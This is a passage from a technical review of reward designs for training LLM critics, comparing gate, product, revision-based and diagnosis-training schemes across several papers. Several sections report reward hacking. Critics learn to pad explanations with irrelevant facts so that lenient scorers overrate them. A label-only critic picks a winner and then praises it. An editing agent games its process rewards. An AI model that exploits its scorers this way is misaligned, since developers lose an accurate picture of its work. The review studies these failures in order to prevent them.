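| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Product | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rationale consistency rose from 25% before training to 37% with the product reward but fell to 21% with the label-only reward, so adding the explanation reward made a difference of about 16 points. This test used a different model for the matching than training did, which makes it less likely that the critic had merely learned what one model counts as a match. The gain was much smaller on creative writing, which a different group of annotators had assessed. Consistency there was 24% before training, 17% with the label-only reward and 25% with the product reward, so the product reward mostly prevented a decline.

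Before training, about 18% of the critic's reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. Training with the label-only reward raised that share to 62%, as if the critic chose a winner and then looked for something to praise. Training with the product reward lowered it to 0.05%. Both critics earned nearly the same reward for correct labels during training, so somebody watching only that reward would have missed the difference.

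When the reward depended only on explanations, the critic's verdicts came to contradict its reasoning. An accurate list of faults earned full reward even if the critic then chose the worse answer, which is a problem in a product, where the verdict matters as much as the explanation.

Better explanations also seem to make a critic more useful for training other models. A model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2 when its rewards came from a critic trained on the product, and 62.0% when they came from a critic trained on labels alone. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

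### Reference explanations written by a model

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write most of its reference explanations because human ones are expensive. Its reward is the strictest form of the product, 1 if the label is right and the explanation agrees with the reference, and 0 otherwise. A scoring model first picks out the decisive reasons in the reference, then checks whether the critic's explanation includes them. If the reference cites a calculation error in an answer and the critic's explanation cites the answer's tone instead, the explanation fails.

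Lai and colleagues were motivated by a difference between two existing critics, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two chose the right label almost equally often on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a bad explanation for 59% of its right labels, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When they used each critic to train an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

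They then trained critics of two sizes with either a label-only reward or the strict product. The last column of the table gives a model's average score on eight benchmarks after training with each critic. The model scored 53.9 before this training.

| Critic | Right labels on HelpSteer3 | Right labels with a bad explanation | Score of the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
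| 8B, label only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, product | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, label only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, product | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The product hardly changed how often the critics chose the right label, but it reduced the share of bad explanations and made the critics more useful for training other models. An exception was IFBench, a test of following instructions, where a model trained with the 8B product critic scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for one trained with the label-only 8B critic and 32.0 before any of this training.

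The explanation figures are less trustworthy than the scores in the last column because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and judged whether explanations agreed with them. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest bad explanations of the models tested, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. It may well explain its choices better than the others, but it also has the advantage of being compared with its own writing.

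Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's judgements against human ones on 53 examples and found an F1 of 0.90. The human judges decided whether each explanation agreed with the reference, but they didn't check whether the reference was right. That matters because, for datasets with only a label, Gemini wrote the reference after being given the label and told to justify it. If two responses were about equally good, it had to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justified the label. A critic that chose the right label but truthfully said there was no important difference would then earn no reward.

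### Partial reward for a right verdict

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read model-written proofs and mark their errors. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, while a recoverable one, such as a slip in notation, has an easy fix. A scoring model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critic's analysis with the experts' notes and gives one of four rewards:

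| Critique | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, all relevant errors found, no important false claims | 1.0 |
| Right verdict, fatal error found, some minor errors missed or minor false claims added | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, fatal error missed or explanation otherwise poor | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

For invalid proofs, the reward is the gate $v(1 + d)$ divided by two, where $d$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, so a lucky guess with $d = 0$ still earns half the maximum.

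Valid proofs need no list of errors, so a correct acceptance always earns 1. The best threshold for rejecting a proof therefore depends on how well the critic can explain errors. Let $q$ be the probability that a proof is invalid and $e$ the average reward for a correct rejection. Accepting the proof earns $1 - q$ on average and rejecting it earns $qe$, so the critic should reject when $q > 1/(1 + e)$. With perfect explanations, $e = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. If the critic never locates the fatal error, $e = 0.5$ and the threshold rises to about 67%. The higher threshold seems reasonable, since an objection without a usable reason is worth less.

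On 94 held-out proofs, Kong and colleagues compared this reward with one for the verdict alone:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Graded reward | 66.1% | 72.1% |

With the graded reward, the critic rejected more invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones, but the difference of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than five proofs and could be luck. Kong and colleagues improved the critic much more by adding expert annotations and repaired proofs to the training data, and by accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. These changes raised the two figures to 79.4% and 85.0%.

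Their benchmark also shows that strong models still reject invalid proofs for poor reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with explanations that didn't meet this requirement. Across the 11 models tested, the requirement lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points.

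These experiments support rewarding explanations as well as verdicts, but they don't show whether a product is better than a gate. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and *R-Align* compare a product with a label-only reward, and *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* compares a gate with a verdict-only reward. The papers' critics, data and scorers differ too much for their results to be compared with each other.

### Errors in the explanation scorer

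Multiplying the verdict reward by the explanation score gives the explanation scorer more power than a gate does. If the scorer wrongly rejects a sound explanation, a gate withholds the bonus but still rewards the correct verdict, while a product cancels the whole reward. A critic that reached the right verdict for an unusual but valid reason would then get no more reward than one that reached the wrong verdict.

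The available checks on these scorers mostly cover an easy part of the task, matching an explanation to a reference. Kong and colleagues found that their scorer agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but it was given the experts' own list of errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that two models gave almost identical rationale-consistency scores, which shows that the matching is repeatable. But both models will penalise a good reason if the reference leaves it out.

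To find out how a flawed scorer affects training, researchers need to know the true quality of every explanation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that quality. A list of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten facts about the request, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These facts have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and find every minimal set of facts that determines the decision regardless of the others.

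A 4-billion-parameter model received the rules, the facts and the decision, and had to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The true quality of an explanation was essentially an F1 score comparing the facts it cited with the facts that mattered. Because the model was given the decision, the task isolates the problem of a right verdict with a wrong explanation.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model with the exact score and with seven flawed versions of it. Before training, the average true quality on new rules was 0.731. The table shows the average after training, with two figures where they trained twice.

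| What the scorer rewarded | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough facts to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the facts that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.714 |
| Exact score, but misreading each fact 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, but with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
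| Exact score, but unable to tell some related facts apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact score, with a language model identifying the cited facts | 0.865 |

Two of the scorers had no penalty for irrelevant facts, and the model learned to pad its explanations under both. In one example it cited eight facts when only three mattered. The explanation's true score was about 0.55, but the scorer that checked only whether enough facts were included gave it full marks. In one of the two runs with that scorer, the average reported quality on new rules reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Average precision similarly doesn't penalize irrelevant reasons at the end of a list.

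The reward for stating the right decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly, so in 137 of 150 training steps all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing. A critic rewarded only for its verdict would have the same problem on easy answers. With either a gate or a product, it would keep learning from those answers because its explanations still vary.

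Random errors did more damage than the experiments of Plesner and colleagues might suggest, in which a model tolerated a wrong reward for a fifth of its groups. A scorer has more chances to make a mistake on an explanation than on a verdict. If it misreads each of ten facts 15% of the time, it gets at least one wrong in about 80% of explanations. With a 5% error rate per fact, the true quality still reached 0.821.

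Arunkumar and colleagues also propose a test to run before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, and measured how often each scorer gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The scorer that checked only the decision made this error 50% of the time, no better than chance. The scorer that required enough facts made it 21% of the time. The scorer that couldn't distinguish some facts made it 3% of the time, and it did little harm in training because GRPO depends mainly on how explanations compare with each other.

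At the same rate of wrong preferences, scorers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that underrated them (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). This is probably because training pushes the model toward the kind of explanation that is overrated, whereas underrating mostly wastes training. But a large enough error in either direction was harmful. Misreading 30% of the facts lowered the true quality to 0.641, about as much as padding did.

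When the experiments were repeated with different software, models and settings, the scorer that required enough facts caused damage in all ten runs, and clearly so in seven. The damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations tested accounts for the difference. The relative harm of overrating was 3.2 in the repeat, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The ordering of the scorers is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

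The good result for the language-model scorer is easy to overstate because it comes from one run and the language model only had to identify which facts an explanation cited. The program still decided whether those facts mattered. A meta-verifier for mathematical proofs has to make that decision too, which is much harder. The critics here also explained the decisions of simple rules instead of finding errors in another model's work.

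The test itself should still work for other critics. A developer could insert known errors into good answers, as McAleese and colleagues did with programs, and write accurate, padded and invented explanations of each error. The developer could then count how often the scorer gave a worse explanation the higher score. This would take far less work than training a critic and then finding out what it had learned to exploit.

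## Other ways to keep verdict and explanation together

A gate and a product both need a scorer for explanations, which critics can learn to exploit. If the task has an answer key, a developer can avoid using one. The generator revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revision is correct, so nobody has to write a reference diagnosis or judge whether the critique was convincing.

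### Rewarding the critic for the revised answer

An answer can start right or wrong and end right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. The table shows how several schemes reward them.

| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct revision (Xi and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement (Xi and colleagues, *ProCrit*) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
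| Correction (Xi and colleagues) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four outcomes (*ReCrit*) | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.1 |

In the experiments by Xi and colleagues described earlier, the rewards for a correct revision and for improvement made the critic too cautious, and the correction reward made it too aggressive.

The aggressive behaviour follows from the payoffs. Suppose an objection fixes a wrong answer as often as it spoils a right one. Under the first two rewards, the critic gains by objecting when an error is more than 50% likely. Under the correction reward, it loses only 0.2 when it spoils a right answer but gains 1 when it fixes a wrong one, so it should object whenever an error is more than about 17% likely ($0.2/1.2$).

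The critic's caution is harder to explain, because a critic that always judged correctly would do best under the first two rewards. Xi and colleagues suggest that rewards based on the generator's answers don't account for the critic's judgement. The generator already answered about two thirds of the test questions correctly, and learning to flag fewer answers as wrong is probably easier than learning which flagged answers really are wrong.

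Under GRPO, every row of the table would train a critic identically. All critiques in a group address the same answer, so only two of the four outcomes can occur in any group, and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into the same pair of advantages. Xi and colleagues built their final method on RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the sizes of the rewards still matter.

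### Training the verdict first and continuing to reward it

The solution that Xi and colleagues chose, *Critique-RL*, has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for its advice. In the second, its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revision is correct and $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the critic judged the original answer correctly. The critic also pays a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage. The weight of 0.2 comes from the paper's main text, while its appendix gives 0.9 for the smaller model on GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark.

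The method needs an answer key but no stronger teacher model. For the warm-up, Xi and colleagues had a small model write critiques and kept those that led to correct revisions. They also trained the generator to follow critiques when revising its answers, then kept it fixed while training the critic.

The next table compares the result with a critic trained only by imitation and with CTRL, an earlier method that uses GRPO and rewards only the outcome of the revision. Each cell gives the accuracy of the final answers, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets. The generator and critic in each row are the same size.

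| Size | Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 36.9 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| 3B | Imitation | 44.2 (66.5) | 69.1 (76.3) | 46.5 (62.0) |
| 3B | CTRL | 46.1 (69.3) | 70.6 (76.7) | 53.5 (62.2) |
| 3B | Critique-RL | 48.6 (82.8) | 75.9 (87.4) | 56.7 (69.9) |
| 7B | None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| 7B | Imitation | 51.8 (67.6) | 78.8 (79.4) | 59.5 (68.7) |
| 7B | CTRL | 53.9 (71.4) | 81.4 (83.4) | 65.0 (71.7) |
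| 7B | Critique-RL | 58.4 (85.2) | 87.7 (90.4) | 65.8 (78.1) |

Critique-RL did best throughout, but its advantage over CTRL was much larger for verdicts (6 to 14 points) than for final answers (1 to 6 points). Better verdicts improve final answers only if the generator can then find the right answer. For the 7B models on AQuA, the difference in final answers was two questions.

Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 3B critic:

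| Training | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 (82.8) | 56.7 (69.9) |
| First stage only | 45.9 (78.7) | 54.7 (68.2) |
| Second stage only | 47.6 (79.7) | 53.9 (66.5) |
| Both stages, without the verdict terms in the second | 47.3 (77.7) | 53.5 (61.6) |

Without the verdict terms, the second stage lowered verdict accuracy on AQuA from 68.2% to 61.6%, slightly below what imitation alone had achieved. With them, accuracy rose to 69.9%. The test removed both the verdict reward and the penalty for drifting, so it's unclear which of them prevented the drop. Replacing the reward for a correct revision with either of the other two rewards lowered scores by less than 1 point on MATH and 2 to 3 points on AQuA.

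An additive reward is risky when a scorer can mistake a plausible explanation for a true one. Critique-RL rewards the explanation by checking the revised answer. If the critic persuasively defends a wrong answer, the generator will probably keep it, and the critic will get no reward for the explanation. Persuasive writing therefore tends to lower the reward for a wrong verdict, whereas it would raise the reward if a scorer judged the text. Critique-RL also rewards the verdict separately, so the critic gets direct feedback on whether it judged the answer correctly, even if the revision fails for some other reason.

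This approach fits tasks with a reliable answer key and a known generator. Its main drawback is that the generator has to write at least one revision for every sampled critique, while Xiao and colleagues' gate requires only the critique and its reference.

### When a bad critique is followed by a good revision

A generator can ignore a wrong critique and still solve the problem on its second attempt, in which case the critic is rewarded. Suppose four critiques all wrongly accept an incorrect answer, and the generator happens to correct it after one of them. If the critic is rewarded for a correct revision, the four critiques get 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the first has an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO. Training then makes that critique more probable, including its wrong verdict. If the generator is equally likely to correct the answer after each of the four, the effect averages out over many groups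 and only adds noise.

A systematic error can arise when a correct verdict comes with bad advice. Suppose critique A wrongly accepts an incorrect answer, and the generator ignores it and finds the right answer 35% of the time. Critique B correctly rejects the answer but proposes a misleading fix, so the revision is right only 10% of the time. The expected rewards are:

| Reward | A, wrong verdict | B, right verdict |
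|---|---|---|
| Correct revision only | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correct revision plus 0.2 for the verdict | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Correct revision plus 0.9 for the verdict | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Gate, $r_{\text{verdict}}(1 + r_{\text{refine}})$ | 0 | 1.10 |

With a weight of 0.2, the wrong verdict still gets slightly more reward. Subtracting the generator's success rate without a critique wouldn't help, because that rate is the same for every critique of the answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

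Such cases may be rare once the critic is good. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o check 600 critiques that had led the generator to fix a wrong answer, comparing them against reference solutions. The verdict was right in 96.2% of them, so a gate would have withheld the refinement reward from only about 23. The sample leaves out correct answers that the critic wrongly rejected but the generator kept. The critiques also came from a trained critic, and wrong verdicts were presumably more common earlier in training.

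Another of their results suggests that revision can help even when the critic's judgement is poor. A generator that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 answered 21.6% of TheoremQA questions correctly before revision. With the CTRL critic, accuracy rose to 29.0% after revision, even though the critic's verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time, about what it would score by accepting every answer. With the Critique-RL critic, whose verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, the final accuracy was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. Much of the improvement in both cases probably came from giving the generator another attempt.

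One remedy is to make the reward for the verdict larger than anything the revision can add. *ProCrit* does this without a gate. Its critic reads drafts that judge whether a post is sarcastic and scores each one 0, 1 or 2. A score of 0 earns the critic 1 point if the draft is wrong and loses it 1 point if the draft is correct, and a score of 2 does the opposite. The reward also includes the improvement term from the table of outcomes and a point for valid formatting.

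Excluding the format point, a critic earns 1 or 2 points for correctly giving a wrong draft the lowest score, depending on whether the revision fixes the draft. If it gives the draft the highest score, it earns −1 or 0. For correct drafts, the ranges are 0 to 1 for the right extreme score and −2 to −1 for the wrong one. A confidently wrong verdict therefore never outscores a confidently right one on the same draft. However, if every critique in a group has the same wrong verdict, training still favours those that lead to better revisions, whereas a gate would give them all the same reward.

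On the MMSD2.0 benchmark, the full reward gave an F1 score of 83.1 after revision, compared with 82.2 without the verdict term and 82.6 without the improvement term. On the older MMSD benchmark, the corresponding scores were 80.7, 79.6 and 79.4. These small differences suggest that both terms help, though the verdict term made the larger difference on MMSD2.0 and the improvement term did on MMSD. The task has only two possible answers, so a critic that correctly rejects a draft has already revealed the right answer, and its explanation matters much less than it would for a maths problem.

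When the generator revised its drafts without a critique, its F1 on MMSD2.0 fell from 81.1 to 75.9. How often a critic gets credit for the generator's own corrections therefore depends on the task and the generator. Before relying on this kind of reward, a developer should measure how the generator's score changes when it revises without a critique.

### Training the generator to handle bad criticism

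*ReCrit* applies the four-outcome reward to the model that receives the criticism. Its critic is a set of templates that challenge the answer, ask for verification or express support. The templates contain no information about the solution, so the model has to work out for itself whether to change its answer. Each GRPO group contains several first answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, so all four outcomes can occur in one group and their different rewards affect training.

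A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy after feedback averaged 45.4% on three science benchmarks before training and 45.0% after training that rewarded only the final answer. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised accuracy to 50.1%, and adjusting the payoffs and giving more weight to the second answer raised it to 53.0%. With these changes, the model changed 8.1% of answers from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong, compared with 2.8% and 2.7% before training. Adding a separate module to decide the final answer raised accuracy to 55.6%, but the share of answers changed from right to wrong also rose, to 4.6%.

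Training the generator this way makes false alarms less harmful but does not make the critic more accurate. It suits a developer who controls the generator and expects criticism from users or from critics that are hard to retrain. It would also complicate a critic's refinement reward, because useless critiques will earn credit more often if the generator corrects itself after an uninformative challenge.

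### Revisions without an answer key

Summaries and conversations have no answer key for checking whether a revision is correct, but a judge can decide whether it is better than the original. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) bases the critic's entire reward on this comparison. For each critique, the generator writes five revisions, and a 72-billion-parameter model compares each with the original twice, swapping the order to reduce bias. A revision scores 1 if the judge rates it better than the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge rates it worse. The critique's reward is the average score, so three better revisions, one tie and one worse revision give a reward of 0.7. Using several revisions makes the reward depend less on one lucky attempt.

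Yu and colleagues compared this method, RCO, with training a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter critic, averaged over answers from five generators.

| Source of the revision | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 17.1% | 42.1% |
| Revised without a critic | 22.9% | 54.4% |
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 21.9% | 60.8% |
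| Critic trained on revisions | 32.3% | 71.0% |

On MATH, the critic trained to write preferred critiques was no better than having no critic. Human evaluators also preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques, by 47.5% to 27.0% with the rest tied. They preferred the critiques themselves by a smaller margin, 38.0% to 29.5%. In conversations, they preferred the other method's critiques and revisions.

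Although the critic received no reward for its verdicts, its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers on RewardBench rose from 69.7% to 77.6%. So rewards based on revisions can improve judgement, at least when the critic compares two answers. Xi and colleagues' critics had trouble with a different task, judging whether a single answer is correct.

RCO gives the critic little incentive to leave a good answer alone. If the critic proposes no change and the generator returns the same answer, the comparison should be a tie, which scores 0.5. A suggestion that makes the answer look slightly better to the judge would score higher, even if the original had no fault. This is acceptable for polishing drafts, but it is a poor way to train a critic whose objections should mean that something is wrong.

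The judge also can't tell from the two answers alone whether the critique caused the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* therefore shows the judge the instruction, the original answer, the critique and the revision. The judge first rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. A critique that the generator ignored should get a low score even if the revision is excellent.

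This reward produced the 2.78-point gain on WritingBench mentioned earlier. A reward based only on whether the revision was better produced a gain of 2.11. The gain was 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, and 0.55 with a critique meant for another piece of writing, so the content of the critique mattered.

However, the overall score isn't a product of the four ratings, so the judge could give a poor critique a high score because it rates the revision highly. As a check on the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, rescored 800 critiques, four for each of 200 prompts. The two models chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores reflect one model's quirks, but both models could overrate fluent prose.

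The joint score suits writing and research reports, where a developer has neither a correct verdict nor a reference diagnosis. For questions with an answer key, it would reintroduce a fallible scorer. Rewards based on correct revisions avoid that problem.

### Training the diagnosis only on real failures

*ExecuCritic* links the diagnosis to the truth about the answer instead of to the critic's verdict. Its critic judges programs, and a test run supplies the correct verdict and the type of any failure. The critic's training loss, which training tries to make small, has three parts:

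1. For every program, the critic learns to give the correct verdict.
2. If a group contains both passing and failing programs, it learns to score the passing ones higher by at least 0.2.
3. For failed programs only, it learns to name the failure type.

The third part looks like a gate, but its condition doesn't depend on the critic's verdict. The table compares it with the gate that Xiao and colleagues use.

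| Program and critic's verdict | Gate | *ExecuCritic* |
|---|---|---|
| Fails, critic says it fails | Rewards the diagnosis | Trains the diagnosis |
| Fails, critic says it passes | No diagnostic reward | Trains the diagnosis |
| Passes, critic says it passes | Rewards the diagnosis | No diagnostic training |
| Passes, critic says it fails | No diagnostic reward | No diagnostic training |

In the second row, a gate withholds the diagnostic reward because the critic has probably defended a faulty program. *ExecuCritic* can safely train on this case because it doesn't score what the critic wrote, so a false explanation can't be rewarded. Instead, it raises the probability of the correct failure type, as in imitation learning. If a program timed out and the critic predicted it would pass, training still makes "timeout" more probable for that program.

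*ExecuCritic* trains the diagnosis on every program that fails, no matter how often the critic misjudges that program, so it doesn't lose training signal on hard answers as the gate does.

This method requires someone or something to supply the correct diagnosis in advance, and a test run gives only the failure type. If a teacher supplied the diagnosis, the method would extend the imitation that Xiao and colleagues use as a warm-up, and the critic would copy the teacher's mistakes along with its wording. The third part of the loss also provides no training on working programs, so only the verdict and ranking parts train the critic not to treat them as faulty.

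The paper does include something closer to a gate, but it controls how much the generator learns from the critic. The generator's ordinary advantage from passing or failing the tests, $A_i$, becomes

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + 0.5\,\rho\, S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the critic's standardised score for program $i$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in the group. If the critic ranks the programs well and $\rho$ is 0.8, its scores have a weight of 0.4. If its ranking is unrelated to the results, they have no effect. A negative correlation reverses them, so the generator learns to do the opposite of what the critic favours. When every program in the group fails, the results contain no ranking to compare with, so the critic presumably adds nothing in the cases where the generator most needs another signal.

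With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system solved an average of 48.3% of problems on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning on test results alone. It also used 10.7 test runs per solved repository task instead of 18.6, because the critic chose which programs to run. These gains come from the whole system, though part of them is due to the diagnosis training, according to the paper's ablations. The approach is a good choice when failures come with a reliable, machine-readable cause, as they do with compilers and type checkers.

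### Lowering the weight of the explanation reward

If an explanation scorer is useful at first but easy to exploit later, a developer could reduce its weight during training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this idea on an agent that edits film trailers, not on a critic. The agent looks at shots, listens to audio and uses editing tools, often over dozens of turns. It receives an outcome score for the finished edit, and a separate language model assigns process rewards to individual turns.

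Zhao and colleagues trained the agent for 50 updates. In one version, the process rewards had a weight of 0.5 throughout. In another, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there. The process rewards at first improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to inspect the footage. With the fixed weight, the agent later reasoned excessively and repeated tool calls. Its process rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

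Over all tasks, the agent scored 0.413 with outcome rewards alone and 0.447 when the process rewards faded out. The benefit was largest for Fine Cut, the longest task, in which the agent adds sound and transitions:

| Reward | Fine Cut score |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.201 |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.239 |
| Outcome and process, decaying weight | 0.293 |

On the three shorter kinds of task, the fixed weight was worse than using no process rewards, and the decaying weight helped little or not at all. Fine Cut had only 26 validation tasks, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

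For a critic, the equivalent would be to reward explanations early in training and then rely increasingly on the verdict. Xiao and colleagues do the reverse, adding the diagnostic reward only in the second stage. Combining a gate with an early explanation reward would also be awkward, because an untrained critic gets many verdicts wrong and so would often receive no explanation reward.

Reducing the weight to zero may also be risky because a critic's explanation is part of what the user wants, whereas the editing agent's intermediate steps matter only because they lead to a good trailer. In the experiments on rationale consistency described earlier, training on labels alone made critics' reasons less like those of human experts. A critic that stopped receiving an explanation reward could similarly keep its accurate verdicts but lose its good explanations. Lowering the weight to a small positive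 value would probably be safer, as would replacing the text scorer with a reward for correct revisions once the generator can use the critic's advice.

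## Testing whether the gate improves feedback

Xiao and colleagues tested their critic on five question sets, of which only HotpotQA had supplied training data. A language model judged whether each final answer was correct.

| Questions | Without a critic | With CRITIC-R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.6% | 57.5% | 5.9 |
| HotpotQA | 48.6% | 50.6% | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% | 76.3% | 1.3 |
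| ASQA | 48.7% | 51.6% | 2.9 |
| PopQA | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |

The average gain is 3.0 points. The gain on HotpotQA is one of the smaller ones, so the critic didn't just learn the quirks of its training questions. An untrained critic lowered the generator's accuracy to 46.8% on HotpotQA and 48.4% on Natural Questions.

### A more cautious critic

Xiao and colleagues also measured how well the critic detects errors. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it calls INCORRECT, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it calls INCORRECT. The paper doesn't define the false-alarm rate, but its other figures roughly fit this reading. Training lowered the average false-alarm rate from 12.9% to 4.6%, but it also lowered recall from 33.1% to 17.7%.

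On average, the generator got about 58 of every 100 questions right before any criticism. The next table applies the two rates to those 58 right answers and 42 wrong ones, counting UNSURE as a pass.

| Per 100 answers | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 13.9 | 7.4 |
| Wrong answers passed | 28.1 | 34.6 |
| Right answers flagged | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Right answers passed | 50.5 | 55.3 |

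The trained critic raises about five fewer false alarms per 100 answers but misses six or seven more errors. Its objections are right more often, with average precision rising from 67.5% to 74.0%. But the number of correct verdicts per 100 answers hardly changes, from about 64 before training to 63 after. Meng and colleagues' measure of discriminability, recall minus the false-alarm rate, falls from 0.20 to 0.13.

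So training mostly made the critic more reluctant to object, as the verdict payoffs encourage, and there is little sign that it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This reluctance can still help, because a missed error leaves the answer as it was, while a false alarm can spoil a right one. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the critic to find errors, because it now misses five in six.

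A separate comparison shows the effect of each training stage. "Improvement" means wrong answers that became right, and "harm" means edits that made right answers wrong.

| Questions | Critic | Improvement | Harm | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 2.6 | 23.1 | 46.8% |
| HotpotQA | First stage only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 48.8% |
| HotpotQA | Both stages | 28.2 | 1.8 | 50.6% |
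| Natural Questions | Untrained | 2.9 | 4.3 | 48.4% |
| Natural Questions | First stage only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 53.3% |
| Natural Questions | Both stages | 16.0 | 4.0 | 57.5% |

After the first stage, the critic had almost no effect, good or bad. The second stage, which adds the gated diagnostic reward, led to many more corrections and only a little more harm. Taken at face value, this is the paper's best evidence that rewarding the diagnosis made the feedback more useful.

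### Figures that don't fit together

Some of these figures are hard to take at face value. The paper doesn't state what the improvement and harm figures are percentages of. The natural reading is that improvement is a share of the wrong answers and harm a share of the right ones. On that reading, the full critic should raise accuracy on HotpotQA by 13.6 points, because per 100 answers it would correct 14.5 (28.2% of the 51.4 wrong ones) and spoil 0.9 (1.8% of the 48.6 right ones).

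| Questions | Critic | Change implied | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | −9.9 | −1.8 |
| HotpotQA | First stage only | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | Both stages | +13.6 | +2.0 |
| Natural Questions | Untrained | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Natural Questions | First stage only | −0.1 | +1.7 |
| Natural Questions | Both stages | +5.7 | +5.9 |

For the full critic, this interpretation fits Natural Questions well but HotpotQA poorly. The HotpotQA gap widens if we treat both figures as shares of all answers.

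Another table in the paper gives the percentage of initially wrong answers that refinement corrected. For HotpotQA this is 38.9%, or 20 of every 100 answers overall. Since accuracy rose by only 2.0 points, the generator must also have changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, more than a third of those it had. Yet the reported harm is 1.8, and the critic raised false alarms on only 5.0% of right answers. For the untrained critic, the same table gives a correction rate of 33.9%, while the comparison of stages gives 2.6.

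The 38.9% also exceeds the critic's recall on HotpotQA, which is 16.7%. If the generator revised only the answers that the critic called INCORRECT, it could have corrected at most 16.7% of the wrong ones. The 38.9% can't be the share of revised wrong answers that were corrected, either. In the same table, 51.7% of all revisions fixed a wrong answer, and the share among revisions of wrong answers must be at least that high. The generator may also have revised answers that the critic called UNSURE, but that would explain only why the figure exceeds recall, not why accuracy rose so little.

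The tables may count different samples of answers or define a correct answer differently. Until someone clears this up, the final accuracies are safer to rely on, and the claims about how many errors the critic repairs on HotpotQA deserve little weight.

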